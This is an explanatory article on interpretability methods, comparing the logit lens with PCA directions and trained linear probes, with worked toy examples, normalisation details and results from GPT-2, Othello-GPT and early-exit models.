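# The logit lens as a linear probe, compared with PCA directions and trained probes

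## Activations and the directions used to read them

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and predicts what comes next. Partway through its computation, it holds long lists of numbers, called activations, that people can't interpret by looking at them. The logit lens turns an activation into a ranked list of words by applying the matrix that the model normally uses only at the end, to score candidates for the next word. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the main directions along which a collection of activations varies. Trained probes are small classifiers fitted to activations with known labels. All three methods take the dot product of an activation with a chosen vector.

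### From a prompt to a prediction

The running example in the CS 221M lecture slides *Probes* is the prompt "the Eiffel Tower is in". A transformer, the network design behind most current language models, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. An embedding matrix, W_E, gives each token a starting vector, which has 1,600 entries in the largest version of GPT-2. If each word of the prompt is one token, the model starts with five vectors.

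From there it works by addition. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information from earlier token positions to later ones, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both parts compute an update and add it to the vector already there. With h_ℓ for the activation after layer ℓ, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write a layer as

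h_ℓ = h_ℓ₋₁ + Attn_ℓ(h_ℓ₋₁) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h′_ℓ is the vector after the attention update and before the MLP's. (The attention term also depends on the vectors at earlier positions, which the notation hides.) Unrolled, the equation gives the activation after any layer as the original embedding plus every update so far. This running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: the stream does no processing of its own, and layers pass information to one another by adding to it and taking linear projections of it.

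Whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer cancels it, so an activation from the middle of the network mixes information from different sources that different later layers will use. Elhage and colleagues point out that the model would behave the same if the whole residual stream were rotated and every matrix that reads from or writes to it were rotated to match, so there is no reason to expect any single entry of an activation to have a particular meaning. Researchers therefore study directions, which are weighted combinations of all the entries.

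The prediction comes from the last position, the one holding "in". After the final layer the model normalises the activation there, which brings it to a standard scale, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. This matrix has one row per vocabulary token. Kongmanee (2025), in *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement*, gives the step as

logits = W_U · LayerNorm(h_L),

with L for the last layer. The result is one number per token, the token's logit. A function called softmax then turns logits into probabilities: it raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total. Suppose a toy vocabulary held only "Paris", "London" and "cheese", with logits of 5, 3 and 1. Softmax would give them probabilities of about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Logits of 105, 103 and 101 would give exactly the same probabilities, because only the differences between logits matter.

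Elhage and colleagues warn against treating W_U as W_E in reverse. A transformer with no layers would compute W_U·W_E, and the best it could do is reproduce how often one token follows another, such as "Obama" after "Barack". The row of W_U for "Paris" is therefore a direction for predicting that "Paris" comes next, not for recording that the current word is "Paris". They also report that in large models the embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a relatively small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, which leaves most of the space free for layers to pass along information that has little direct effect on the logits.

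### Scoring an activation along a direction

A row of W_U is a vector of the same length as an activation, and a logit is the dot product of that row with the normalised final activation: multiply entry by entry, then add up. Any other vector w of the right length can play the same part. It assigns an activation h the score

w·h + b,

where b is a constant that moves the zero point. The score grows as h extends further along w, and the activations that score exactly zero form a flat boundary cutting the space in two. If the question is one of degree, the score itself is the answer. For a yes-or-no question the sign is enough.

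At its output, a language model is already a linear classifier with one class per token. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cautions that some theoretical work derives linear structure in activations from the softmax output, but only for the last layer, immediately before W_U. No one has proved that these derivations extend to the middle of the network.

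A feature, in this literature, is any property of the input that might have a trace in the activations: whether the text concerns France, whether its tone is positive. A feature is linearly readable if one fixed direction recovers it across many inputs. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, make this exact under the name of linear accessibility. Let z(x) be the feature's true value for a text x, and h(x) the activation. A vector w reads the feature on a set of texts S, to within an error ε, if

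|w·h(x) − z(x)| < ε for every x in S.

The set S is part of the definition. A direction that works on encyclopedia sentences carries no guarantee for computer code.

Garg and colleagues distinguish this from linear representation, the claim that the activation h is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by the value of its feature. The vector that builds a feature into the activation is generally not the right vector for reading it out. Suppose a two-entry activation stores "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (1, 1), and a text has cat-value 2 and happy-value 3. The activation is 2·(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1) = (5, 3). Reading it with the cat vector (1, 0) gives 5, because "happy" adds 3 to the score. The vector (1, −1) gives the correct value, 2, because its dot product with the happy vector is zero. A good reading direction has to be insensitive to the other features, so it can differ greatly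 from the direction along which the model stores the feature being read.

The contamination also limits how much linear readouts can recover. Suppose a model stores m features, at most k of which are active in any one text. Classical results on compressed sensing show that an activation with on the order of k·log(m/k) entries can store them all if the decoder can be non-linear. Garg and colleagues prove that with linear decoding, the number of entries needed grows roughly with k² instead. These theorems are about the best possible arrangement of features, not about any actual model, but they show that features can be stored in an activation as a plain sum even when no set of linear scores can recover them.

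The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that models store features as directions. How far this holds in real models is an empirical question. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version, on which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has counterexamples: the survey lists studies that found days of the week arranged in a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers arranged on a spiral in three other models. The weak version has plenty of support and is hard to refute, because showing that one feature isn't linear doesn't show that the others aren't. A linear score can still pick out a single day on the circle, such as Tuesday, because a straight line can separate any one point of a circle from the rest. But no single direction can represent the cyclic order, in which Sunday is next to Monday.

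### Where the direction comes from

The logit lens, PCA and trained probes differ mainly in how they set w in the formula w·h + b. CS 221M divides the literature in the same way, into decoding from existing structure, unsupervised learning and supervised classification.

The logit lens takes its directions from the model instead of fitting them to a dataset. It applies the final normalisation and W_U to an activation from an earlier layer, so each row of W_U serves as a direction w. For the Eiffel Tower prompt, it scores "Paris" and every other token at any chosen layer.

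To find directions with PCA, researchers run the model on many prompts, such as "the Tokyo Tower is in", and collect the activations. They then compute the direction along which the activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation, and so on. Barez and colleagues trace the use of PCA on neural networks to work by Jeffrey Elman in 1991, who applied it to the hidden states of a small recurrent network to track how they changed with each word of a sentence. PCA doesn't label the directions, so someone has to work out what, if anything, each one corresponds to.

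A trained probe's directions come from labels. A researcher labels each prompt, for example by whether it is about a landmark in France or one elsewhere, and an optimiser finds the w and b that best predict the labels from the activations. Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) list three drawbacks in *Lenses*, a set of course notes: the labels must exist beforehand, each layer needs its own probe, and the result may not reflect what the model does in its original task of predicting text.

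| Method | Source of the directions | Data needed | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Rows of the model's output matrix, W_U | None beyond the activation itself | Tokens, ranked by score |
| PCA | Greatest variance in a set of activations | Many activations, without labels | Coordinates along unnamed directions |
| Trained probe | Fit to labelled examples | Many activations, each with a label | A class, or a predicted number |

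### Present, readable, used

A successful readout does not show that the model uses the information, whichever method supplies the direction. Information is present in an activation if some procedure, however elaborate, can recover it. It is linearly readable if a single score w·h + b, or one such score per class, is enough to recover it. The model uses it if later layers depend on it to produce the output. Anything linearly readable is present, but information can be both without the model using it. Barez and colleagues give the example of leftovers from earlier processing, which can remain in the residual stream and be perfectly decodable even though no later computation uses them.

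Othello-GPT, a small model trained on the board game Othello, provides a numerical example of these points. Othello is a two-player game on an eight-by-eight board, in which players capture the opponent's discs by enclosing them and flip them to their own colour. The model is a transformer with eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can place a disc. It was trained to predict legal next moves from lists of earlier moves, with no description of the board in the data. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) recovered the state of the board from the model's activations with a non-linear probe, but linear probes did poorly, which suggested that the activations represented the board in a form that was not linearly readable.

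Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, probed the same model using different labels. The earlier probes classified each square as black, white or empty, while the new ones classified it as mine, yours or empty, from the standpoint of the player about to move. Late in the network, the non-linear probe for black and white reached 98.7% accuracy and the linear one 74.8%. The linear probe for mine and yours reached 99.6%. A linear probe on a network with random weights reached only 34.4%, which rules out the probe alone as the source of the high accuracy.

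The two labellings carry the same information for anyone who knows whose turn it is, but a linear probe can't convert one into the other. If ownership is +1 for mine and −1 for yours, and the turn is +1 for black to move and −1 for white, then a disc's colour is the product of the two numbers, and no weighted sum of them reproduces that product. About half the squares are empty on average over a whole game, so a probe that read emptiness perfectly and guessed every colour would score close to 75%, which may explain that figure. A failed linear probe may therefore simply mean that the researcher chose the wrong labels. The basic finding doesn't depend on one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, tested seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all of them induce the layout of the board.

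These accuracies don't measure whether the model uses the directions. To find out, Nanda and colleagues ran a causal test, which changes an activation along a direction and measures the effect on the output. To turn one of the opponent's discs into the player's own, they added the "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at every layer. They then compared the model's top-scoring moves with the moves legal on the altered board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it left out. Over 1,000 test positions, the change reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02, so the directions used to read the board can also be used to control the model's moves.

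A model can use a direction and still have other ways to reach the same output. Nanda and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix at every layer, which is effectively the logit lens, to find the earliest layer at which the top-scoring moves were all legal. They compared it with the earliest layer at which the linear probe got all 64 squares right. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared before the correct board, and this happened more often as the board filled up. Yet pushing activations along the board directions in those end games still redirected the moves, with an average of 0.112 errors. They explain this by proposing that the model has several circuits for finding a legal move, some of which may not need the full board.

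## How the logit lens works

The readout that found legal moves in the middle layers of Othello-GPT fits on one line. For an activation h from any layer and token position, the logit lens computes

softmax(W_U · norm(h)),

where norm is the model's own final normalisation. A researcher runs the model on a prompt, saves the activation, normalises it, multiplies it by W_U to get one logit per vocabulary token, converts the logits to probabilities and sorts the tokens. At the last layer the formula is simply the model's output step, so the lens and the model agree exactly. At earlier layers it applies W_U to vectors that W_U never receives in normal use, and only experiments can tell whether the resulting tokens mean anything.

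### What the normalisation does

Most language models use either LayerNorm, as GPT-2 does, or RMSNorm, as Llama and Gemma do. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) covers both with one formula:

norm(h) = g ⊙ Ph / σ(h) + b.

Here P subtracts the mean of h's entries from every entry, σ(h) is a positive number that measures the activation's size, and ⊙ is entrywise multiplication. The gain g and bias b are vectors that the model learns in training. RMSNorm leaves out P and b.

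For the activation (6, 2, 1), with every gain equal to 1 and no bias, LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 3, to get (3, −1, −2), then divides by the standard deviation, 2.16, to get (1.39, −0.46, −0.93). RMSNorm divides by the root mean square, 3.70, to get (1.62, 0.54, 0.27). Both results have length √3, and (60, 20, 10) would give the same two vectors. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) shows that, in general, LayerNorm removes the part of a vector that lies along (1, 1, …, 1) and scales the rest to length √d, where d is the number of entries. An activation's original length therefore has no effect on the lens. With LayerNorm, its mean has no effect either, so (106, 102, 101) gives the same output as (6, 2, 1).

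Removing the mean changes activations little in practice. In *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024) passed a million tokens of Wikipedia through seven models and found that activations have, on average, almost no component along (1, 1, …, 1), even in models that use RMSNorm. Length matters more because it grows from layer to layer, as they also found. Without the division by σ(h), longer activations give larger logits, and softmax turns larger logits into more extreme probabilities. In the toy vocabulary of "Paris", "London" and "cheese", halving all three logits reduces the probability of "Paris" from 0.867 to 0.665 and doubling them raises it to 0.982, without changing the order of the tokens. An unnormalised lens can therefore show confidence rising with depth when only the length of the activation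 has changed.

The gain and bias can also change the order. *The Hard Decision Layer* (2026) gives the usual reason for applying the final normalisation in full, which is that W_U was trained on its output. Some implementations do not do this. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how models count characters, skips the normalisation for vectors that have already come out of a normalisation layer. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) fixes σ at its final-layer value, which makes each layer's contribution to the logits linear, so the contributions can be added together.

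Whether to apply the final RMSNorm matters even more for vectors that aren't activations. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, built a vector for each of 171 emotions in Gemma 2 27B by averaging its activations on stories about that emotion and subtracting the average over all the emotions. Multiplying the "guilty" vector by W_U directly gave "guilt" as the top token. Applying the RMSNorm first pushed "guilt" out of the top five and filled the list of top tokens for "sad" with word fragments. Some of the norm's gains are as large as 82. Hollowell argues that an ordinary activation has a baseline that limits their effect, and that subtracting the average removes this baseline, so the gains amplify directions unrelated to the emotion.

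*Backward Lens* (2024) reports a case where normalising helped. It applies the lens to gradients, the vectors that training uses to update a model. Gradients close to zero length give roughly the same tokens as a vector of zeros, and rescaling them first produced more tokens related to the target word, "Paris". These results needn't conflict, because rescaling the length helped with the gradients, while the gains made the results worse for the emotion vectors.

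Hollowell adds a practical warning about TransformerLens, a software library for studying activations. By default it folds the final normalisation into W_U, so a researcher who multiplies by W_U there may be including a step they meant to skip. The folding works because P and g can act on the rows of W_U instead of on the activation. The row w_t for token t becomes u_t = P(g ⊙ w_t), and the logit is

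u_t·h / σ(h) + w_t·b,

exactly as before. This form of the equation is also the basis for calling the lens a linear probe.

### Leaving out the later layers

Because the residual stream is a running sum, the final activation is any earlier activation plus everything that later layers add. If F_k is the total update from layer k, the model's actual logits are

W_U · norm(h_ℓ + F_ℓ₊₁ + … + F_L).

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes the logit lens as this expression with every F set to zero.

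Suppose activations have two entries and the vocabulary has only two tokens, "Paris", whose row in W_U is (3, 0), and "France", whose row is (0, 3). The model uses RMSNorm with gains of 1. At a middle layer the activation is (1, 7). Its root mean square is 5, so it normalises to (0.2, 1.4), and the lens gives "Paris" a logit of 0.6 and "France" 4.2. The later layers then add (6, −6). The final activation, (7, 1), normalises to (1.4, 0.2), and the logits swap. The lens gives "France" a probability of 97% at the middle layer because it decodes that activation without the later layers' update, while the model's final output gives "Paris" 97%.

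The derivation applies only to transformers that normalise the input to each attention or MLP part but don't normalise the residual stream itself, which is how most current models work. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies Leela, a chess-playing network that normalises the stream after each addition. Leela's final activation isn't a plain sum, so the paper sets the later attention and MLP outputs to zero but keeps the later normalisations.

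The lens also replaces the later layers' contributions with zero, which Belrose and colleagues point out is somewhat arbitrary. Later layers may shift the output in a similar way on nearly every prompt, and the model can come to rely on that average shift as a constant correction. If the last few layers always lowered the logit of "the" by 4, for example, the lens would leave out the correction and rank "the" too high at every earlier layer. Barez and colleagues describe the lens as revealing what the model would predict if computation stopped at a given layer. That is a fair description of the calculation, but the model was not trained to stop at that layer.

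### What the lens found in GPT-2

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens under that name in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. A commenter later noted that a paper on BERT, an earlier language model, had used essentially the same technique a few months before. In the post, nostalgebraist applied the lens to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, as the model processed part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. nostalgebraist took the activations after LayerNorm's rescaling but before its learned gain and bias.

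One set of plots showed the top token at each layer and position. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess was "oreceptor", which later changed to the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", an early guess was "million" and the final prediction was a comma, where the paper has "billion". The guesses generally went from nonsense in the earliest layers to shallow guesses with the right part of speech or style, and then to better ones, though some of these phases were sometimes missing.

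A second set of plots took the model's final top token and followed its rank through the layers. It was usually among the leading candidates by the middle of the network, even when another token was still first. The third used KL divergence, which compares whole probability distributions instead of single tokens. For distributions p and q it is

Σ p(t) · log(p(t)/q(t)),

summed over all tokens t, and it is zero only when the two are identical. By this measure, the readout was closer to the final output than to the input after just one layer, and then converged fairly smoothly.

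The token the model had just read almost never appeared at the top, which led nostalgebraist to suggest that GPT-2 immediately converts its input into predictions. Commenters objected that the KL divergence of p from q generally differs from that of q from p, so a large jump away from the input on one plot may be small on another. New plots comparing each layer with the input still showed a jump after the first layer, but it was far smaller. The input token often ranked in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257, well above the bottom. On BLOOM and OPT 125M, by contrast, the lens often returns the input token itself.

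*interpreting GPT* applies the logit lens to a short text that repeats the unusual word "plasma". The first sentence says that people who say "plasma" sometimes mean a state of matter, and the second breaks off after "Other times, when people say plasma". GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word ranked low in the readout until the last few layers. The model must have kept enough information about the first "plasma" to copy it, so a low rank in the middle of the network doesn't show that the information is missing. At the position of the first "plasma", the input token was unusually well preserved. This may be how the model keeps rare words available for copying, although "G" and "PT" were not preserved as well at their first appearance in the GPT-3 abstract.

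More recent models also tend to give unreadable results in early layers. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) applies the lens to Llama as it continues a French sentence, and the tokens become more interpretable from the middle layers onwards. Researchers disagree over what English words in such readouts imply. Hollowell used the normalised lens on Gemma 2 27B to find where each emotion's own word ranked among 256,000 tokens. The median rank improved from about 23,700 at layer 22 to 5,400 at layer 23. This change was much more abrupt than the smooth refinement in GPT-2, but Hollowell was testing emotion vectors, not single activations.

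### Why it works, and a model on which it would fail

A model could make the same predictions as GPT-2 but give nonsense under the lens. *interpreting GPT* describes a thought experiment in which every layer first rotates its input in some arbitrary way. No information is lost, because later layers can take the rotations into account, but W_U matches only the final arrangement. In the toy model above, a quarter turn would change the middle activation from (1, 7) to (−7, 1). The lens would then give "Paris" −4.2 instead of 0.6 and "France" 0.6 instead of 4.2, although the activation would hold the same information.

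Real transformers mostly don't do this, and nostalgebraist offers two reasons. The first is residual connections: each layer adds its output to what is already there, so by default a direction keeps its meaning from one layer to the next. The second is weight decay, a training penalty on the squares of the model's weights. The squares of ten changes of size 0.1 add up to 0.1, compared with 1 for a single change of size 1, so the penalty favours spreading a computation over many layers that each alter the activation slightly.

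Together, the two reasons would predict a gradual shift from activations that resemble the input to ones that resemble the output. They don't explain the sudden change after the first layer, as noted in the post. One commenter answered that the embedding already predicts the next token, but poorly, because it uses a single word, and that the first layer greatly improves the prediction by adding context. This is plausible, but it doesn't account for early readouts such as "Garland", which aren't sensible guesses of any kind. Neither residual connections nor weight decay guarantees a shared arrangement across layers, so how well the lens works has to be checked for each model.

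### Reading a lens table

Researchers usually present the results as a grid with layers along one side and token positions along the other. Each cell shows the top token and is shaded by the token's probability or rank, or by the entropy of the whole distribution. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser tool that displays such grids for models including Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. For "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the cell for "Tower" at layer 20 has "France" first and "Paris" third.

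A reader who saw only the top token would miss "Paris". "France" is an odd guess for the word after "The Eiffel Tower". In the middle of a prompt, then, the lens can show words associated with the text so far, as well as candidates for the next token.

Ranks can track a token before it becomes the top prediction. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a twelve-layer model reads the sequence A B C A B, and C may enter the top 20 at layer 6 but reach first place only at the end. Ranks don't show the size of the gaps between tokens, however, since a token in third place might have a probability of 20% or 0.001%. Probabilities show these gaps, but they depend on the normalisation, and almost all of the vocabulary appears equally close to zero.

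Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is low when one token has nearly all the probability, whichever token that is. The toy distribution over "Paris", "London" and "cheese" has an entropy of about 0.64 bits, and its entropy would be the same if "Paris" and "cheese" swapped probabilities.

A rank cut-off can hide much of what the logit lens detects. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) gave models statements with an unstated middle step, such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located", where the unstated step is Spain. Scripted agents then unanimously gave a wrong answer, and Ni and Zou looked for the unstated step in the activations of models that conformed. They counted it as readable if it was among the top 100 tokens, which is less than 0.1% of the vocabulary. In the chosen layers of three models, the logit lens met this test at most six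 percentage points more often for the correct entity than for an unrelated one. The Jacobian lens, a corrected version of the logit lens, met it 22 to 85 points more often. Without the cut-off, however, the logit lens also ranked the correct entity above the unrelated one, about as strongly as the Jacobian lens in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly more strongly in Gemma 4.

### Hidden arithmetic in current models

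In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026) applied the lens to DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (one trillion). They asked questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" and inserted meaningless filler, such as a row of dots, before the answer. On sums that required the model to recall one fact, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 54% to about 72%. The filler text doesn't show what the model does with the extra positions, so they applied the final RMSNorm and W_U at every layer and filler position, and measured how often the highest-scoring number was one of the correct intermediate values.

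When DeepSeek V3 got a two-fact sum right, the first fact was most readable in the first few filler positions and the second further along. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both facts were still readable but the sum was missing, which suggests that it recalled the numbers but failed to add them. These results include only numbers, so other words may have ranked above the correct value in any given cell.

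The measurement also requires knowing the right values in advance, so Brauer and colleagues tried to recover them without that knowledge. They kept only the second half of the layers, where the lens is more reliable. They then subtracted each token's average probability over all examples, to discount tokens that score highly whatever the question. Finally, they added up the remaining scores over layers and positions. For one-fact sums on DeepSeek V3, the missing fact was among the top two numbers in 84.8% of the questions the model answered correctly. For two-fact sums, the top two numbers were both right in only 35.2% of cases.

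Giving the top 50 tokens to a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, raised the two-fact figure from 35.2% to 82.3%. Some of this gain probably comes from the second model's own knowledge. When Brauer and colleagues replaced the two correct numbers in the list with random ones, Sonnet still named both correct numbers in 39.2% of cases, presumably by working them out from other tokens such as the names of elements. The 35.2% is therefore a better measure of what the lens reveals by itself. Even with a second model, the lens can't show any part of the computation that takes place in attention patterns or along directions that W_U doesn't pick up.

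### One token at a time

W_U has one row per vocabulary token, so the lens can only output single tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, so no row corresponds to the whole word. Lincroft and colleagues describe a workshop participant who entered "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". "Steward" ranked highly at several middle layers, but the model's final prediction was "co", which is presumably the start of "copilot" but is easy to mistake for a malfunction.

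The limit comes from the vocabulary, not from how models represent words. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied twelve models and found that they reassemble split words in their early layers. Attention brings in a signal from the earlier pieces, and the MLP combines it with the current piece. The paper tested whether the activation for a split word came to match the activation for the same word as a single token, so it covered only words that have a single-token form, which "Colosseum" does not.

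Phrases cause the same difficulty. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, use a prompt that describes the boundary around an object with gravity strong enough to trap light. To reach the answer, "event horizon", the model should first work out that the object is a black hole. At layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B, the Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth, but "black" could also be the start of "black coffee". Adding the directions for "black" and "hole" doesn't solve the problem, because the sum is the same for "hole black". Ni and Zou worked around the limit by looking for the first token of each important word in a name, which leaves the same ambiguity.

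Other methods can return whole phrases. Patchscopes and SelfIE insert the activation into a new prompt and have the model describe it, but familiar word associations can override what the activation contains. Template Lens scores phrases from a list that someone must write beforehand. Concept Lens, by Gong and colleagues, takes likely first tokens from an existing lens, has the model complete them into phrases, and scores each phrase against the original activation. Across 2,400 test prompts on five models, it placed the right phrase in the top ten 36.6% of the time with the Jacobian lens, compared with 21.7% for Template Lens. When the researchers added the right phrase to the candidates, it reached the top ten in at least 80% of cases, so most failures occurred because the phrase was never among the candidates.

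## In what sense the logit lens is a linear probe

A linear probe trained to predict the next token from a middle layer has one row of weights per vocabulary token. It computes one score per row and passes the scores through softmax. The logit lens does the same arithmetic with the rows of W_U. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) accordingly lists the lens among linear probes, and Belrose and colleagues use the word "probe" for W_U with a fitted map in front of it.

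1. A linear probe is a linear map from activations to scores over a set of labels, usually followed by softmax.
2. The lens is such a map, with W_U as its weights and the vocabulary as its labels.
3. Pretraining fitted W_U to predict the next token from the normalised activation at the last layer.

The lens is therefore a linear probe trained at the last layer and applied, without further fitting, at an earlier one.

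W_U is a linear map, like a linear probe, but it was trained differently. A probe is ordinarily trained while the model stays fixed. Pretraining changed W_U and the rest of the model together, so the final activations also adapted to W_U. GPT-2 also uses the transpose of W_U to turn input tokens into vectors, as *interpreting GPT* explains, so its W_U is a compromise between the two uses.

Researchers can also score the lens as they would any other classifier. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) takes a set of prompts that each have a known next token and counts how often the lens ranks that token first at a given layer. For example, "the Eiffel Tower is in" counts as correct at layer 20 only if the lens ranks "Paris" first there. The score of a probe trained on the same labels would be directly comparable. W_U has no row for a label such as "this text is about a French landmark",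 so someone must choose tokens to stand in for it.

### Dividing by the activation's size

The lens isn't strictly linear in h, because the normalisation divides by σ(h), which itself depends on h. The map is linear in norm(h), but it also helps to see what the division does to a comparison between two tokens, s and t. In the folded form of the lens, where u_t is the row for token t after absorbing the gains, the difference between their logits is

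(u_s − u_t)·h / σ(h) + (w_s − w_t)·b.

With RMSNorm the bias term disappears, and dividing by σ(h) can't change which token has the highest logit. The boundary between any two tokens is therefore flat, as in any linear classifier. In the toy model of "Paris" and "France", "France" has the higher logit whenever the second entry of the activation exceeds the first. With LayerNorm the bias term remains, and the boundary bends slightly because σ(h) varies between activations.

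### Reading a layer where nothing was fitted

A more serious objection is that W_U was not fitted to the layer it is applied to. *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between writing systems, warns that the lens can be poorly calibrated for this reason, especially in early layers. The study applies the lens only to the last ten layers and treats the results as a sign that information is decodable, not as direct evidence of what causes the output.

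Even if the objection is right, the lens is still a linear probe, because a linear classifier stays linear on unfamiliar data, though it may do badly there. How much the mismatch hurts the lens's performance depends on the model's training. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning in Early-Exit LLMs* (2024) compares two versions of the language model T5, one with extra training that adapted W_U to the intermediate layers and one without. In the version without it, the token the model finally chose climbed the ranking more slowly from layer to layer. *LayerSkip* (2024) trains a model to produce output from many depths through one shared output matrix. The objection doesn't apply to that model, since training fitted the matrix to the earlier layers too.

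For ordinary models, the lens's success is more informative than its failure because the lens isn't fitted to the layer it reads. A trained probe can learn a task from its labels, and Kongmanee notes that high accuracy is often too easy to reach when the task is simple and the activations have many entries. If the lens ranks the right token first on many prompts, the activations at that layer must already be aligned with W_U. If it fails, the answer may still lie along directions that W_U doesn't match. Kongmanee also connects high lens accuracy with experiments in which researchers control a model's output through its activations, but this is a further claim that needs a causal test.

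### The lens as step zero of training

The idea that the lens is a probe "initialised to W_U" can be taken literally. Let W be the weights of a probe with one row per token and, for the next few paragraphs, let h be an activation that has already been through the final normalisation. The probe computes the logits Wh and the probabilities q = softmax(Wh). The target p is either the true next token, with probability 1, or the full distribution that the model eventually produces. The usual training loss is the cross-entropy, −Σ p(t)·log q(t), and its gradient with respect to W is

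(q − p)hᵀ.

A training step subtracts a small multiple η of this matrix from W, so row t changes by −η(q(t) − p(t))h. The row moves towards h if the probe gave token t too little probability, and away from h if it gave too much. When W starts as W_U, the probe is exactly the logit lens before the first step.

In the toy model, the normalised activation at the middle layer is (0.2, 1.4), and the lens gives "Paris" 3% and "France" 97%. Suppose the true next token is "Paris". Then q − p is about (−0.97, 0.97), and a step with η = 1 changes the "Paris" row from (3, 0) to (3.19, 1.36) and the "France" row from (0, 3) to (−0.19, 1.64). The new logits are 2.55 and 2.25, so "Paris" now has 57%. The activation hasn't changed, so the improvement comes entirely from the label, which is why researchers have to test trained probes on examples they didn't use for fitting.

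At the last layer, with the model's own output as the target, q equals p, so the gradient is zero and training leaves W unchanged. At an earlier layer, the average gradient over many texts is generally not zero, so training moves W away from W_U.

Retraining all of W in the largest GPT-2 means training 50,257 × 1,600 weights, or about 80 million, for a single layer. All 48 layers would take about 3.9 billion weights, more than twice as many as the model itself has. The tuned lens instead leaves W_U fixed and, for each layer, trains a constant vector and a 1,600 × 1,600 matrix A that is applied before W_U. A has 2.56 million weights per layer. It starts as the identity matrix, so the tuned lens also begins exactly at the logit lens.

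Leaving normalisation aside, full retraining could reach the matrix W_U·A, so with unlimited data and training time the larger probe should do at least as well. In practice, Belrose and colleagues found that a new unembedding matrix needed considerably more training steps and larger batches than the map A, and often ended with worse perplexity, a measure of prediction error. This may be because a rare token is seldom the target, so few examples move its row in the right direction, whereas every token's error contributes to the gradient for A.

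### Experiments that start a probe from W_U

Engineers have tested this starting point on language models to make them faster rather than to interpret them. In early-exit systems, output heads attached to middle layers let the model skip the remaining layers once one head's prediction is confident enough. Each head maps an activation to a distribution over the vocabulary, so a head with only a normalisation and a linear layer is effectively a next-token probe.

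In *EE-Tuning*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2024) added such heads to Llama 2-Chat models and trained them on about 1.3 billion tokens, keeping the original model frozen. They initialised the heads either randomly or by copying the model's final normalisation and output matrix. Before training, a copied head is the logit lens. Their reason for copying resembles the usual explanation of why the lens works, which is that each layer changes the residual stream only slightly. The copied heads converged faster, but the random ones nearly caught up, and both kinds performed similarly on downstream tasks.

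In *Accelerating Large Language Model Inference with Dynamic Self-Speculative Decoding*, Valade (2024) ran a similar comparison on Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found less benefit from copying. The copied heads started with a lower loss, but the randomly initialised ones quickly overtook them. The copies also tended to be overconfident, with low entropy even when they were wrong. In early exit, an overconfident head stops the model too soon.

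The two training losses may account for part of the disagreement. Pan and colleagues used cross-entropy on the true next token. Its gradient is large when a head is confidently wrong, and for a linear head with fixed normalisation, the loss has no poor local minima where training could get stuck. Valade trained the heads to match the model's output using a KL divergence with the head's distribution as its first argument. The gradient of that loss almost vanishes when a head puts nearly all its probability on one wrong token, so a head that starts as an overconfident copy of W_U would improve slowly. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the loss, and the models and training settings also differed. Both still indicate that W_U is a useful starting point for a probe at middle layers, but not the best set of weights.

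### The difference between two rows

Many probes answer yes-or-no questions, and W_U contains a great many of these. If the next token must be either "queen" or "king", the softmax denominators cancel and the log of the odds is

log(P(queen)/P(king)) = (w_queen − w_king)·norm(h).

This is the formula for logistic regression, the standard method for training a binary probe, with the difference between two rows as its weights. It gives the model's own odds at the last layer and the lens's odds at earlier layers. GPT-2's 50,257 rows form about 1.26 billion pairs, each of which provides a binary probe without any labels.

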